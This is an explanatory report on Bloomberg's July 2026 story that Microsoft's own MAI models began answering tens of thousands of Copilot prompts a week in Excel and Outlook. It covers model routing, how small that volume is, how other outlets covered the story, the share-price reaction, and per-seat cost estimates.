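# Bloomberg's July 2026 report on Microsoft's MAI models answering Excel and Outlook prompts

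## What are MAI models, and what happens to a prompt typed in Excel or Outlook?

MAI models are AI models built by Microsoft's own AI division, Microsoft AI. Microsoft also pays to use OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude models. A prompt is a request that a user sends to an AI model, such as "summarise this email thread". Models from all three companies can answer prompts in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's paid AI assistant for work, which people use inside Excel, Outlook, Word, PowerPoint and Teams. On July 7, 2026, Bloomberg reported that MAI models were completing tens of thousands of prompts a week in Excel and Outlook, work for which Microsoft had relied more heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic.

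A user of Excel or Outlook would probably not have noticed the change, because so much other software sits between the user and the model.

### One request, step by step

In *Agent Mode in Excel is now generally available on desktop*, tmobrien (2026) suggests that readers of Microsoft's Excel blog try a prompt for a loan calculator that works out the monthly payment from the amount, interest rate and term, with a schedule that splits each payment into principal and interest. The user clicks the Copilot icon in the lower-right corner of Excel and types the prompt into a pane. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, the pane opens in an editing mode, in which Copilot can change the workbook directly. Users can switch to a mode that drafts a plan first, or to one that only chats.

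A typed prompt reaches the model through a harness, the software that also gives the model tools, context and memory and carries out its actions. Microsoft owns the harness in Excel whichever company's model it uses, and Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) presents this as an advantage in training its own models.

When Microsoft first previewed Agent Mode, the version of Copilot that edits the sheet itself, *Building Agent Mode in Excel* (tmobrien, 2025) described what the harness adds to a prompt. A large workbook, with the details of every chart and table, would overwhelm any current model, so the harness sends a compact "blueprint" with the prompt. The blueprint contains the layout, the values, the objects on the sheet, and a map of which formulas depend on which cells. If the model needs more, the harness fetches it. The harness also supplies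 a condensed reference to Excel's thousands of functions and commands. The blueprint is nearly blank when a user asks for a loan calculator in an empty workbook, but it might be most of what the model reads when the user asks it to find the mistake in a ten-sheet budget.

All of this reaches the model as tokens, the small pieces of text used to count and bill a model's input and output. The blueprint, the reference material and the model's own working all add to the count, so the bill for a one-line request can cover many more tokens than the line itself contains.

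Software also has to choose which model answers a prompt, a step called routing. Excel users can pick a model from a menu, but the default setting is Auto, in which, as tmobrien put it, "Copilot will attempt to choose the best model for you". Microsoft has explained only loosely what "best" means. In its application card for Copilot, which describes how the product works and its limits, Microsoft wrote of matching the needs of each feature, such as speed or creativity, to the right model. Copilot had been routing prompts for nearly a year by July 2026. When OpenAI's GPT-5 came to Copilot in August 2025, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that a router would select a model for each prompt, depending on whether it called for a faster or a deeper response. On its April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said Copilot's chat had several models by default, with "intelligent auto routing" among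 them.

The model then answers a simple question with text. For the loan calculator, it writes a plan and then code, which the harness runs on the workbook. The results go back to the model, which generates the next step or a correction, and this loop continues until the system determines that the task is complete, so one prompt can set off several rounds of work by the model. tmobrien reported that the harness has the model write small tests before it acts, because many spreadsheet errors produce a wrong number without any warning. These tests brought double-digit improvements in accuracy. The calculations stay on the sheet as live formulas, so the schedule recalculates if the user later changes the interest rate.

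The user watches the cells fill in and can press Stop. Microsoft made this way of working the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint in late April 2026.

Ordinary requests in Outlook, such as summarizing a long thread or making a draft reply more polite, take a shorter path. Copilot adds relevant emails and files that the user has permission to see, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It then sends the enlarged prompt to a model, runs safety, security and privacy checks on the response, and shows the user the text. Outlook has no menu for choosing a model. *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds access to multiple AI models*, a guide from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, lists Outlook under "Automatic only".

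Microsoft can change the model without changing anything on the screen. tmobrien called the reasoning part of Excel's system "model-agnostic by design", meaning engineers can replace the model without changing the parts that read and edit the workbook. The model runs in a data centre, so nobody has to install anything. In July 2026, Office Watch's *Microsoft quietly swaps the AI inside Excel and Outlook* noted that the Copilot button kept the same look and position when the model behind it changed.

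The menu in Excel would not have helped users much in identifying the model either. Even in November 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* listed only OpenAI and Anthropic models as choices, so a prompt that went to an MAI model presumably got there through Auto. Excel also resets the user's choice after each session, so someone who prefers Claude has to select it again every time. A different model may build the loan calculator differently, or badly, and the user would have only the result to judge by.

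### The MAI models up to June 2026

Microsoft AI introduced its first in-house models on August 28, 2025. MAI-Voice-1 turned text into speech and could generate a minute of audio in under a second on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Microsoft was already using it for spoken news and podcasts in its consumer Copilot. Microsoft AI trained MAI-1-preview, a text model, on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips and put it on LMArena, a public site where people compare the answers of different models. It planned to try the model on some text tasks in Copilot over the following weeks.

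In the spring of 2026, though, the MAI models that Microsoft was promoting in its Office apps generated images. MAI-Image-2, which works from a written description, came out on March 19. MAI-Transcribe-1, which turns speech into text in 25 languages, came next. MAI-Image-2-Efficient, about 41% cheaper than MAI-Image-2, followed on April 14, and Microsoft made it available for editing images in Microsoft 365 the same month. On the April 29 earnings call, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that MAI models were already powering image generation in PowerPoint and Bing. Transcription in Copilot and Teams was still in development. Nadella's prepared remarks, delivered ten weeks before the Bloomberg story, included no MAI model for spreadsheets or email.

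Then, on June 2, Microsoft announced seven models at once at Build, its annual conference for developers. Five of them work with images or sound, as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) sets out:

- MAI-Image-2.5 and MAI-Image-2.5-Flash create and edit pictures. The Flash version is for bulk work, at $19.50 per million tokens of image output against $47 for the full one.
- MAI-Transcribe-1.5 raised the number of languages for transcription from 25 to 43.
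- MAI-Voice-2 and MAI-Voice-2-Flash generate speech. Flash is for spoken assistants, where any delay is awkward.

The other two handle text and code, and they matter more here. MAI-Thinking-1 is a reasoning model, meaning it generates intermediate working before it answers. It has about a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 35 billion of them on any one token. The number used per token largely determines how much computing each token takes, and so how much the model costs to run. It can take in 256,000 tokens at once, roughly a 600-page document. It scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and about 53% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, where it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a blind comparison over 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

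Microsoft AI also stressed that it had trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so the model's abilities do not derive from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Few outsiders could try it that summer, because Microsoft offered it only in private preview at Build and did not open a public preview until August (Microsoft, 2026).

MAI-Code-1-Flash is much smaller. The keynote gave its size as 5 billion active parameters; Willison (2026) listed the total as 137 billion. Microsoft AI trained it inside the harness of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. It solved 51.2% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 35.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. On a related test it used up to 60% fewer tokens.

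Microsoft AI trained its Excel model from MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model. Skill at coding carries over to spreadsheet work, at least in part, because the Excel harness completes tasks by running code that the model writes. Microsoft had mentioned an MAI model tuned for Excel in its Build keynote, five weeks before Bloomberg's report, though it did so during a pitch to companies that might want to customise models of their own.

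### The OpenAI and Anthropic models in Copilot before July 7

Microsoft (2025) added Claude models from Anthropic, its second outside supplier after OpenAI, to Microsoft 365 Copilot on September 24, 2025. They were first available in Researcher, a tool for long research tasks, and Copilot Studio, where companies build their own assistants. By January 2026, users of Agent Mode in Excel could choose between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

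*M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (Berry, 2026), an analyst's report updated on June 12, found that OpenAI's models were still the default in Copilot generally. Claude was the default in a few newer features, including Copilot Cowork, which handles longer jobs for users. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, Claude was off unless an administrator turned it on.

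On its roadmap page, Microsoft dates four new language models from the two companies between late April and July 7:

- **April 27, GPT-5.5 Thinking (OpenAI).** NitinAgrawal (2026), in *Available today*, announced it for Copilot Chat, Word, Excel and PowerPoint, with an emphasis on deeper analysis and work in several steps.
- **May 7, GPT-5.5 Instant (OpenAI).** This one was for quick responses, and according to Collab365's *Microsoft brings GPT-5.5 Instant model to Copilot Chat and Studio* it went first to Copilot Chat.
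- **May 28, Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic).** Brekelmans (2026), in *Available today*, announced it for Copilot Cowork at once, with Copilot Chat, Excel and PowerPoint to follow.
- **July 2, Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic).** The rollout began with Copilot Cowork and PowerPoint, as Collab365's *Claude Sonnet 5 rolls into Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported, and not with Excel.

That page omits Claude Fable 5, a more powerful Anthropic model whose rollout has a June 10 entry in Microsoft's blog index. It was never a likely choice for everyday prompts, because it was off by default and had only a limited private preview in Excel and PowerPoint. Those details come from itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators. The model may no longer have been available by July. HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* reported that US export controls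 had forced Anthropic to disable it worldwide shortly after launch, but also that Microsoft had not confirmed a permanent removal from Copilot.

The newest outside models in general use in Excel on July 7 were most likely GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.8. Microsoft's announcements of those two models do not mention Outlook, so it is less clear which models Outlook used. Outlook users could not choose a model, and OpenAI's models were Copilot's general default, so one of them probably handled most of the email work. GPT-5.6, the OpenAI model that Microsoft later compared with its own model in Excel, reached Copilot on July 9, two days after Bloomberg's report.

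## What did Bloomberg report, and how much usage did it describe?

Nearly everything new in Bloomberg's story came from one person, whom the reporter, Brody Ford, did not name. That person was the source for both the figure of tens of thousands of prompts a week and the statement that Excel and Outlook had previously "relied more heavily" on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ford combined this with earlier news and public remarks by Microsoft executives to describe a company starting to replace its suppliers' models with its own.

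Tens of thousands of prompts a week is very little for a product as widely used as Copilot. MAI models probably answered well under 1% of the prompts in Excel and Outlook, though nobody outside Microsoft can work out the true share.

### What the unnamed person told Bloomberg

Taken literally, "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 99,000 prompts. Averaged over a week, that is about two to ten a minute worldwide.

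Even this range assumes that the person was counting requests typed by users, as Bloomberg's word "prompts" suggests. If the figure came from an internal log of calls to the model, the number of user requests could be several times lower, because one request in Excel can set off several calls.

The other statement, that the apps had "relied more heavily" on outside models, includes no numbers. It would be true whether OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of prompts had fallen from 100% to 99.9% or had fallen by half. It also doesn't separate the two suppliers, which would have been useful for Outlook, where OpenAI's models probably handled most of the prompts.

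Microsoft declined to comment to Bloomberg. It also declined to comment to the payments news site PYMNTS, according to that site's *Microsoft Quietly Shifts Thousands of Office Prompts to In-House AI*. This is weak evidence either way, since companies often decline to discuss leaks whether or not they are accurate. So on July 7, readers had to rely on one person's account and Bloomberg's judgement that this person was in a position to know.

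That word has held up fairly well for Excel, where Microsoft AI confirmed in a July 23 post that an MAI model was live. The support is thinner for Outlook. The same post listed it among the products for which Microsoft AI was still training models, while Satya Nadella, in a July post covered in ITPro's *We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models*, included it among the services where Microsoft had piloted them. Both descriptions could be true of a small trial. Microsoft AI's post contained no count of prompts, so it did not confirm the number.

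We have some reason to believe the number anyway, because someone who knew how much people use Copilot and wanted to exaggerate the MAI models' progress would have picked a bigger one. But tens of thousands sounds like a lot to anyone who doesn't know the total.

### What was already public

Ford wrote that the scale of this use had not been reported before, though much of the rest of the article had been.

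Microsoft's dependence on outside models in Office was already public. In September 2025, Holmes, in *Microsoft to Buy AI From Anthropic in Partial Shift From OpenAI*, reported that Microsoft would pay for Anthropic's technology for some features in the Office apps. But Directions on Microsoft (2026), the research firm that published Berry's analysis of Claude in Copilot, warned in June that it was "not always clear which model is used for some features". This helps explain why the news had to come from an insider.

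In March 2025, a Microsoft spokesperson had already said the company used "a mix of models" that included OpenAI's, Microsoft AI's and open-source ones, according to PYMNTS. The spokesperson did not specify which product used which model.

The most specific public clue was the Excel model that Microsoft had mentioned at Build. In the keynote, Microsoft AI described it as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on public and private benchmarks, and up to ten times more efficient. In its launch post, *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Microsoft AI made the slightly stronger claim that the model matched GPT-5.4. These claims covered only test results and efficiency. An attentive reader could have guessed that Microsoft meant to use the model in Excel, but would not have known whether it had started doing so, or that Outlook was also involved.

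Ford also drew on earlier Bloomberg stories about Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI. Suleyman had said that Microsoft aimed to spend less on Anthropic's models by using its own, and that a Microsoft model would take over transcription in Teams and other products within months. These remarks from a named executive are good evidence of what Microsoft wanted, but they don't show how many spreadsheet and email prompts had moved to its own models.

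Bloomberg interpreted the change in Excel and Outlook as an effort by Microsoft to cut the cost of AI and avoid depending on other labs. Suleyman's remarks make that motive plausible, but the number of prompts doesn't support it, because Microsoft might have sent the same number to an MAI model just to test how good the model was.

The new information was that MAI models were handling live prompts in Excel and Outlook, and roughly how many. All of it came from the unnamed person.

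### What Ford did not report

The story lacked most of the details that would let a reader judge how important the change was:

- Ford did not identify the model. The likely candidates were the two for text and code, but the story did not narrow it down.
- Nor did Ford describe the tasks. Making an email more polite is much easier than finding the error in a ten-sheet budget. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* has the MAI models working on "selected tasks", but that qualification is not in Bloomberg's text.
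- The customers are missing as well. The prompts could have come from large companies, home subscribers, Microsoft's own employees or a test group.
- Ford gave one number for both apps. Excel might account for nearly all of it, or Outlook might.
- There was no total for the prompts that people send in the two apps, so the story had no percentage.
- Ford gave no measure of cost or quality: nothing on what Microsoft saved per prompt, or whether users liked the answers as much.

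These gaps leave room for very different situations. Microsoft may have been sending a random one in every thousand prompts to an MAI model and comparing users' reactions. This would test the model on everything people do in Excel and Outlook, and its share could rise quickly if it did well. Or Microsoft may have been sending the model every request of one uncommon type. The change would then be permanent and complete for those requests, and might never extend to others. Either arrangement could produce 50,000 prompts a week. Nadella's talk of pilots fits the first better, but it came later and does not rule out the second.

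### How small is tens of thousands of prompts a week?

The best public number to set against the report is the count of paid seats, each of which is one user's paid subscription to Microsoft 365 Copilot. On its earnings call of July 29, three weeks after the story, Microsoft (2026) announced that it had passed 30 million. Dividing the seats by the prompts gives:

- 30,000,000 ÷ 99,000 ≈ 300 seats for each weekly MAI prompt, at the top of the range
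- 30,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1,500 seats for each weekly MAI prompt, at the bottom

In other words, for every 300 to 1,500 people with a paid seat, MAI models answered one prompt a week.

Estimating MAI's share of all Copilot prompts in Excel and Outlook requires assuming how often people use Copilot there. The simplest assumption is one prompt per seat per week across the two apps, or 30 million prompts a week. MAI's share would then be between 0.07% and 0.33%.

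One prompt a week is a guess, because Microsoft does not publish the average for the two apps. The seat count could also be wrong for this estimate. It was 20 million in late April, so it may have been a little under 30 million on July 7. If the count included home users' prompts, the total should include them too. Microsoft had nearly 95 million consumer subscribers to Microsoft 365 in April. The table shows how much these choices matter.

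| Assumption | Total prompts a week in the two apps | MAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million seats, one prompt each | 30 million | 0.07% to 0.33% |
| 20 million seats (the April count), one prompt each | 20 million | 0.10% to 0.50% |
| 30 million seats, five prompts each | 150 million | 0.01% to 0.07% |
| 30 million seats, but only one in ten sends a prompt | 3 million | 0.7% to 3.3% |
| 30 million seats and 95 million consumer subscribers, one prompt each | 125 million | 0.02% to 0.08% |

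MAI models' share of the prompts is above 1% only if hardly anyone uses Copilot in Excel and Outlook. For the share to be 10%, the two apps together would need to have under a million prompts a week, or at most one for every 30 paid seats. That is hard to reconcile with the July call, on which Microsoft said Copilot's average weekly engagement was on a par with that of Outlook and Teams. The comparison covers Copilot everywhere, including its chat app, so most of the activity might be outside Excel and Outlook. Still, it would be strange if people who used Copilot that often almost never used it on a spreadsheet or an email.

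Microsoft's figures for Purview, its compliance and data security tool, provide a rough check. Purview had audited 35 billion Copilot interactions by the April call and over 50 billion by the July call 13 weeks later, an increase of about 15 billion, or 1.15 billion a week. The MAI prompts in Excel and Outlook were between one in 12,000 and one in 58,000 of those interactions.

This comparison understates MAI's share in the two apps, because the audited interactions come from Copilot generally. It is more useful for testing the assumption of one prompt per seat. That assumption gives 30 million prompts, about one in 38 of the interactions that Purview audited each week. If Excel and Outlook together accounted for more than that, which seems likely for two of the most used Office programs, then one prompt per seat is too low, and MAI's real share was below the 0.07% to 0.33% range. The check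 is loose because both of Microsoft's totals are rounded, and an audited "interaction" may not be the same thing as a prompt.

Outsiders can't calculate MAI's exact share for July 2026 because both numbers in the fraction are uncertain. The numerator comes from one person's phrase, which covers a fivefold range. Only Microsoft has the denominator, which would need to cover the same two apps, kinds of customer and week as the numerator, and use the same definition of a prompt. Any precise percentage would therefore be a guess, but the share is very small under any reasonable assumption.

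A volume this low would also not have needed many users. Microsoft announced in July that ten organisations, including Boeing and AstraZeneca, had each bought 60,000 or more seats. If everyone with a seat at one of them sent one prompt a week, and an MAI model answered it, that would make at least 60,000 prompts a week. One large customer could therefore account for all the reported use, though there is no sign that Microsoft ran its trial this way.

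### Was Microsoft "replacing" OpenAI and Anthropic?

Bloomberg's headline used the word "replace", but the text was more cautious, saying that Microsoft was "starting to" make the change and that the MAI prompts were a "small share". Campus Technology described this as a small portion of Microsoft's overall AI usage, which would also include GitHub Copilot, Bing and other products. A small share of that total could in principle be a large share of usage in Excel and Outlook, but judging by the calculation above, it was probably small there too.

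The word "replace" is accurate for a single prompt. If an MAI model summarized an email thread on July 7, an OpenAI model most likely did not. Microsoft's models answered tens of thousands of prompts a week that would otherwise have gone to a supplier's model.

The word "replace" is misleading for the apps as a whole. It normally implies that the old supplier ends up with less work, and there is good reason to doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic did. Copilot gained about 10 million paid seats between the April and July calls. If each new seat sent only one prompt a week in Excel or Outlook, that added 10 million prompts a week, at least 100 times as many as the MAI models were handling. Existing users were also sending more, as Microsoft reported in April that queries per user had risen by nearly 20% in a quarter. Unless the new customers ignored Copilot in these two apps, OpenAI's and Anthropic's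 models were almost certainly answering more Excel and Outlook prompts in July than in the spring.

Microsoft was also still bringing in its suppliers' newest models, including GPT-5.6. "Starting to" better describes what Bloomberg found, though a start on this scale could also have been a test that Microsoft might abandon.

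## How did other outlets and investors react?

By July 14 the story had appeared in at least eight languages, but all the coverage appears to have relied on Bloomberg's one unnamed source. Microsoft's shares rose on the day of the report, by 1.75% or about 2% depending on the account, but that was an ordinary gain for a software company on a day when investors were moving money out of chip stocks.

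### Where the follow-up stories got their information

Other outlets mostly summarised Bloomberg's report. PYMNTS came closest to doing its own reporting by asking Microsoft for comment, but it didn't get one. Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* (2026) also drew on TechCrunch, which had named Amazon, Uber, Meta and Accenture as companies trying to rein in their AI spending. That is useful background but doesn't confirm anything about Excel or Outlook.

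Some retellings made the evidence look stronger than it was. PYMNTS credited the news to "unnamed sources", although Bloomberg had cited only one unnamed person. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI’s and Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) said that this person had described a growing concern inside Microsoft about the cost of its suppliers' best models. Bloomberg did discuss cost, but as its own interpretation, backed by Mustafa Suleyman's public remarks. A reader of SiliconANGLE would reasonably think that an insider had explained Microsoft's motive.

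One of the most faithful versions of Bloomberg's report was a Chinese article, *微软自研AI模型MAI开始接手Office应用 逐步替代OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026), from the technology news site IT之家 ("IT Home"). It kept the attribution to a single source, the phrase about relying "more" on OpenAI and Anthropic, and the warning that MAI's share of usage was still small.

### What the other outlets added or changed

Some headlines made the change sound finished. *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook* (Sunil, 2026) does this, although Sunil writes in the first sentence that Microsoft is "starting to replace" the models. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sostituisce GPT e Claude con i suoi modelli MAI* and InternetUA's *Менше витрат на ШІ. Microsoft замінює ChatGPT і Claude власними моделями* (2026) also use the Italian and Ukrainian words for "replaces". Bloomberg is partly to blame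 because its own headline used "replaces", but it limited the claim to "some apps", which the Italian and Ukrainian headlines left out. Other editors were more careful. For example, *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic models for its own in apps* (Hess, 2026) makes clear that the change was just beginning.

The Next Web's *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic out for its own AI* (2026) reported that Microsoft was using MAI models where "cost or data residency favours them". Data residency means keeping customers' data in a particular country or region. The article credited the claim to Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's text doesn't mention data residency.

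The Next Web's guess that Microsoft might be moving prompts to MAI models because of data residency is plausible, at least for prompts that would otherwise go to Anthropic. Directions on Microsoft had explained in June that prompts for Claude leave Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States. A European bank might well object to that, and an MAI model running in Azure could avoid the problem. The argument was much weaker for OpenAI, whose models in Copilot ran in Azure at the time. No evidence has emerged that Microsoft chose which prompts to move on this basis.

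Campus Technology added the phrase "selected tasks" to Bloomberg's account, a week after The Next Web used it in an article. Campus Technology may have taken the phrase from that article, or both outlets may have made the same assumption, so its appearance in both doesn't confirm that it's accurate.

*Microsoft впроваджує власні AI-моделі в Word і Excel*, an article by Стецюк on the Ukrainian site gagadget, cited Bloomberg but named the two apps as Word and Excel instead of Excel and Outlook. The site published the story in seven languages. Judging by the page addresses, six versions named Word, and only the English one named Excel and Outlook. This looks like a single mistake that spread through translation.

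Later evidence also points to Outlook rather than Word. Satya Nadella's July post listed Outlook among the products already using MAI models. Copilot Chat and PowerPoint were next, according to *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic*, a French article on the post, and Word was in neither group.

The remaining changes were smaller, though a couple of them could mislead:

- Sunil left out "more heavily", so that Microsoft simply "had previously relied on" OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that it no longer did. Sunil also described OpenAI's restructuring and its talks with Microsoft over a larger stake as current news, apparently from a ZDNET article about Microsoft's plan to use Anthropic's AI in Word and Excel, which was news in September 2025.
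- Channel Insider added that Copilot handles "millions of prompts every week". That is true but far too low, and it makes MAI's share look much bigger. If Copilot handled five million prompts a week, 50,000 of them would be 1%. Of the weekly interactions that Purview audited, 50,000 is about 0.004%.
- InternetUA dated the launch of the seven MAI models to late May. Microsoft announced them on June 2.

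### GPT-5.6 becomes the preferred model

Two days after Bloomberg's story, OpenAI announced that its newest model would be preferred in most of the Office apps. *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) covers Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Copilot Cowork. It doesn't mention Outlook, so it doesn't show which models were handling email.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 made it harder to read the Bloomberg story as a sign of a break between Microsoft and OpenAI. In it, Nitin Agrawal, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot's core, welcomed the model and said he looked forward to continuing to build with OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reported that the two companies had also worked together to tune GPT-5.6 for office work. That work must have begun before July 7, so Microsoft was preparing to give OpenAI a bigger role in Excel while sending some Excel prompts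 to its own models.

Anthropic's Claude had been the default model for Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint since May, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* (2026), but GPT-5.6 displaced it as the preferred model. IDM also noted that Microsoft had not said whether it would reverse the May defaults, or how "preferred" would work alongside the menu of models in Copilot Chat. OpenAI didn't define the word either. It presumably means the model that Copilot uses unless the user or the router picks another. If so, the July 9 change probably affected far more Excel prompts than the change Bloomberg had reported.

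Claude stayed in first place for about two months. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing chief, had told Fortune in March that "every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill". If he is right, a change of preferred model is weak evidence of whether Microsoft is leaving a supplier for good.

Microsoft had until then run OpenAI's models for Copilot itself, but it would now also send some prompts to OpenAI's own servers. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, presented this as a way to get new models sooner. A subprocessor is an outside company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. The setting was initially off for eligible customers, but it would turn on automatically unless an administrator acted before July 24. The arrangement gave The Next Web's point about data residency some force against OpenAI as well, though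 only after the article had come out.

None of this contradicts Bloomberg's report, because Copilot could use GPT-5.6 for most requests in Excel and still send a small number to an MAI model. But it is evidence against headlines like SiliconANGLE's, which used the word "ditching", and against Sunil's account of two companies "drifting apart". Several follow-up stories had been more sensible in their body text. The Next Web saw no sign of a "full divorce", and Campus Technology wrote that Microsoft did not appear to be moving away from either supplier.

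### Did the report move Microsoft's share price?

Before crediting a rise in a share price to news, we need to account for movement that would probably have happened anyway. We can do this by subtracting the market's move, checking for other news about the company, and comparing what is left with the stock's usual daily swing.

The size of Microsoft's gain on July 7 is uncertain. Neither 1.75% nor "about 2%" comes with closing prices for July 6 and 7, so we can't check them directly. The nearest firm prices come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), which had Microsoft at $385.49 at 11:00 a.m. on July 6, down $5.00 from its previous close of $390.49. The 1.75% may also reflect a price from during the day. Barchart's *Stock indexes fall as chip stocks sink and crude soars* names nine software companies whose shares closed more than 1% higher on July 7, but not Microsoft, the biggest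 software company. That could be an oversight, or Microsoft could have lost part of its gain by the close.

If the higher figures are right, though, Microsoft's rise looks more impressive when measured against the main indexes, which fell that day. The S&P 500 and Nasdaq Composite figures are from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower on AI trade rotation, rising oil prices* (2026), and the Nasdaq 100 figure is from Barchart.

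| Index | Index's move on July 7 | Microsoft's lead if it rose 1.75% | Microsoft's lead if it rose 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.45% | 2.20 points | 2.45 points |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.16% | 2.91 points | 3.16 points |
| Nasdaq 100 | −1.77% | 3.52 points | 3.77 points |

Microsoft's lead of two to four points over these indexes is weak evidence of a reaction to the story, because chipmakers caused much of the indexes' fall that day. Samsung's profits had disappointed investors, and Reuters had reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing its own chip. A fund that tracks semiconductor stocks lost more than 4%. Meanwhile, investors were putting money into software. Of the nine software companies on Barchart's list, seven rose by more than 2%, including Salesforce, ServiceNow and Intuit, and Workday rose by more than 4%. Barchart listed only stocks that rose, so the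 average software company did worse. Still, a rise of 1.75% or 2% would have put Microsoft towards the bottom of that group, so little or none of its rise can be attributed to the Bloomberg story.

Microsoft's stock had also risen twice the week before Bloomberg's report. On July 1 it rose 3% while the S&P 500 fell 0.2%. The Motley Fool's *Why Microsoft Stock Surged Today* (2026) attributed the rise to investors moving from AI chips to AI software and to a new long-term deal for Microsoft. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* reported chip stocks falling again on July 2, when Microsoft closed up another 1.6%.

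Business Insider reported on July 6 that Microsoft was laying off 4,800 people in its Xbox and sales units. Late that morning, Microsoft was the only stock down among the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology stocks. Some of the next day's rise may have been a recovery from that drop. If the stock finished July 6 near its 11:00 price, a gain of 1.75% would have taken it to about $392, less than 0.5% above its July 2 close.

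The rise also wasn't large by Microsoft's own standards. StatMuse's closing prices for June 5 to 18 give nine daily changes, with an average size of about 1.6%, up or down, and four of them were bigger than 1.75%. This is a small sample from a rough period for the stock, which fell to a 14-month low of $355.07 on June 25, according to Trading Economics' *Microsoft Stock Price Hits 4-week High* (2026). But it is close enough in time to show that a move of this size was unremarkable that summer.

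Some of the stock's rise may have come before the report. Sunil linked to a copy of Bloomberg's story on Yahoo Finance, and the digits at the end of its URL look like a time stamp for 16:19 UTC, or 12:19 p.m. in New York, nearly three hours after trading opened at 9:30. If Bloomberg published at about the same time as Yahoo, any earlier gain could not have been a response to the story. Minute-by-minute prices would show whether the stock jumped shortly after noon, which would be much better evidence of a reaction than the change over the whole day.

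The rise can't be credited to the report, because the shift from chips to software is enough to explain the day's gain. The report may have had a small effect, since cheaper models could raise Microsoft's profits, and some investors may have cared more about the move toward those models than about the number of prompts they answered. But investors had known since June that Suleyman wanted to spend less on Anthropic.

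## Why does Microsoft want its own models to answer these prompts?

Microsoft's main reason is probably cost, especially that of Anthropic's models. Customers pay a fixed monthly fee for Copilot in Excel and Outlook, but Microsoft pays to answer each prompt, so it keeps more of the fee if it uses a cheaper model. Cost is a much weaker reason to replace OpenAI's models, which Microsoft can use through 2032 without paying for the licence.

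Microsoft can't have saved much money by using its own models for the prompts that Bloomberg reported in July. If it wanted to cut costs, it was thinking of the prompts it might move later.

### What a month of prompts costs

A Copilot seat has a list price of $30 a month, though many customers get 20% to 40% off, as Foley reported in *Microsoft's Q3 FY26 Take-Aways* (2026). The fee is the same for someone who asks Copilot two questions a month and someone who has it rebuild budgets all day, even though the second person costs Microsoft far more.

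This has begun to show a little in Microsoft's results. On the company's July call, chief financial officer Amy Hood reported a slightly lower gross margin percentage in the segment that includes Office, and linked it to heavier use of Copilot. Gross margin percentage is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product. The segment's operating margin still rose to 58%.

To get a sense of the cost per seat, suppose that one fairly heavy user sends prompts in Excel and Outlook for a month. Microsoft doesn't publish average usage, so these figures are assumptions:

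- The user sends 10 prompts on each of 20 working days, or 200 prompts.
- Each prompt takes 20,000 input tokens, including the workbook's blueprint and any repeat rounds. That makes 4 million for the month.
- Each prompt produces 1,500 output tokens, or 300,000 for the month.

The June 2026 version of GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists prices for models in GitHub Copilot. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5, and MAI-Code-1-Flash cost $0.75 and $4.50.

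| One seat, one month | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | MAI-Code-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million input tokens | $20.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| 300,000 output tokens | $7.50 | $1.50 | $1.35 |
| Total | $27.50 | $5.50 | $4.35 |
| Left from a $30 fee | $2.50 | $24.50 | $25.65 |
| Left from a $21 fee (30% off) | −$6.50 | $15.50 | $16.65 |

Each prompt costs Microsoft about 14 cents with Opus 4.8 and about 2 cents with MAI-Code-1-Flash. With Opus, Microsoft loses money on the discounted seat before paying for anything else. The difference matters much less for a light user. Someone who sends 20 prompts a month would cost Microsoft $2.75 with Opus and 44 cents with the MAI model.

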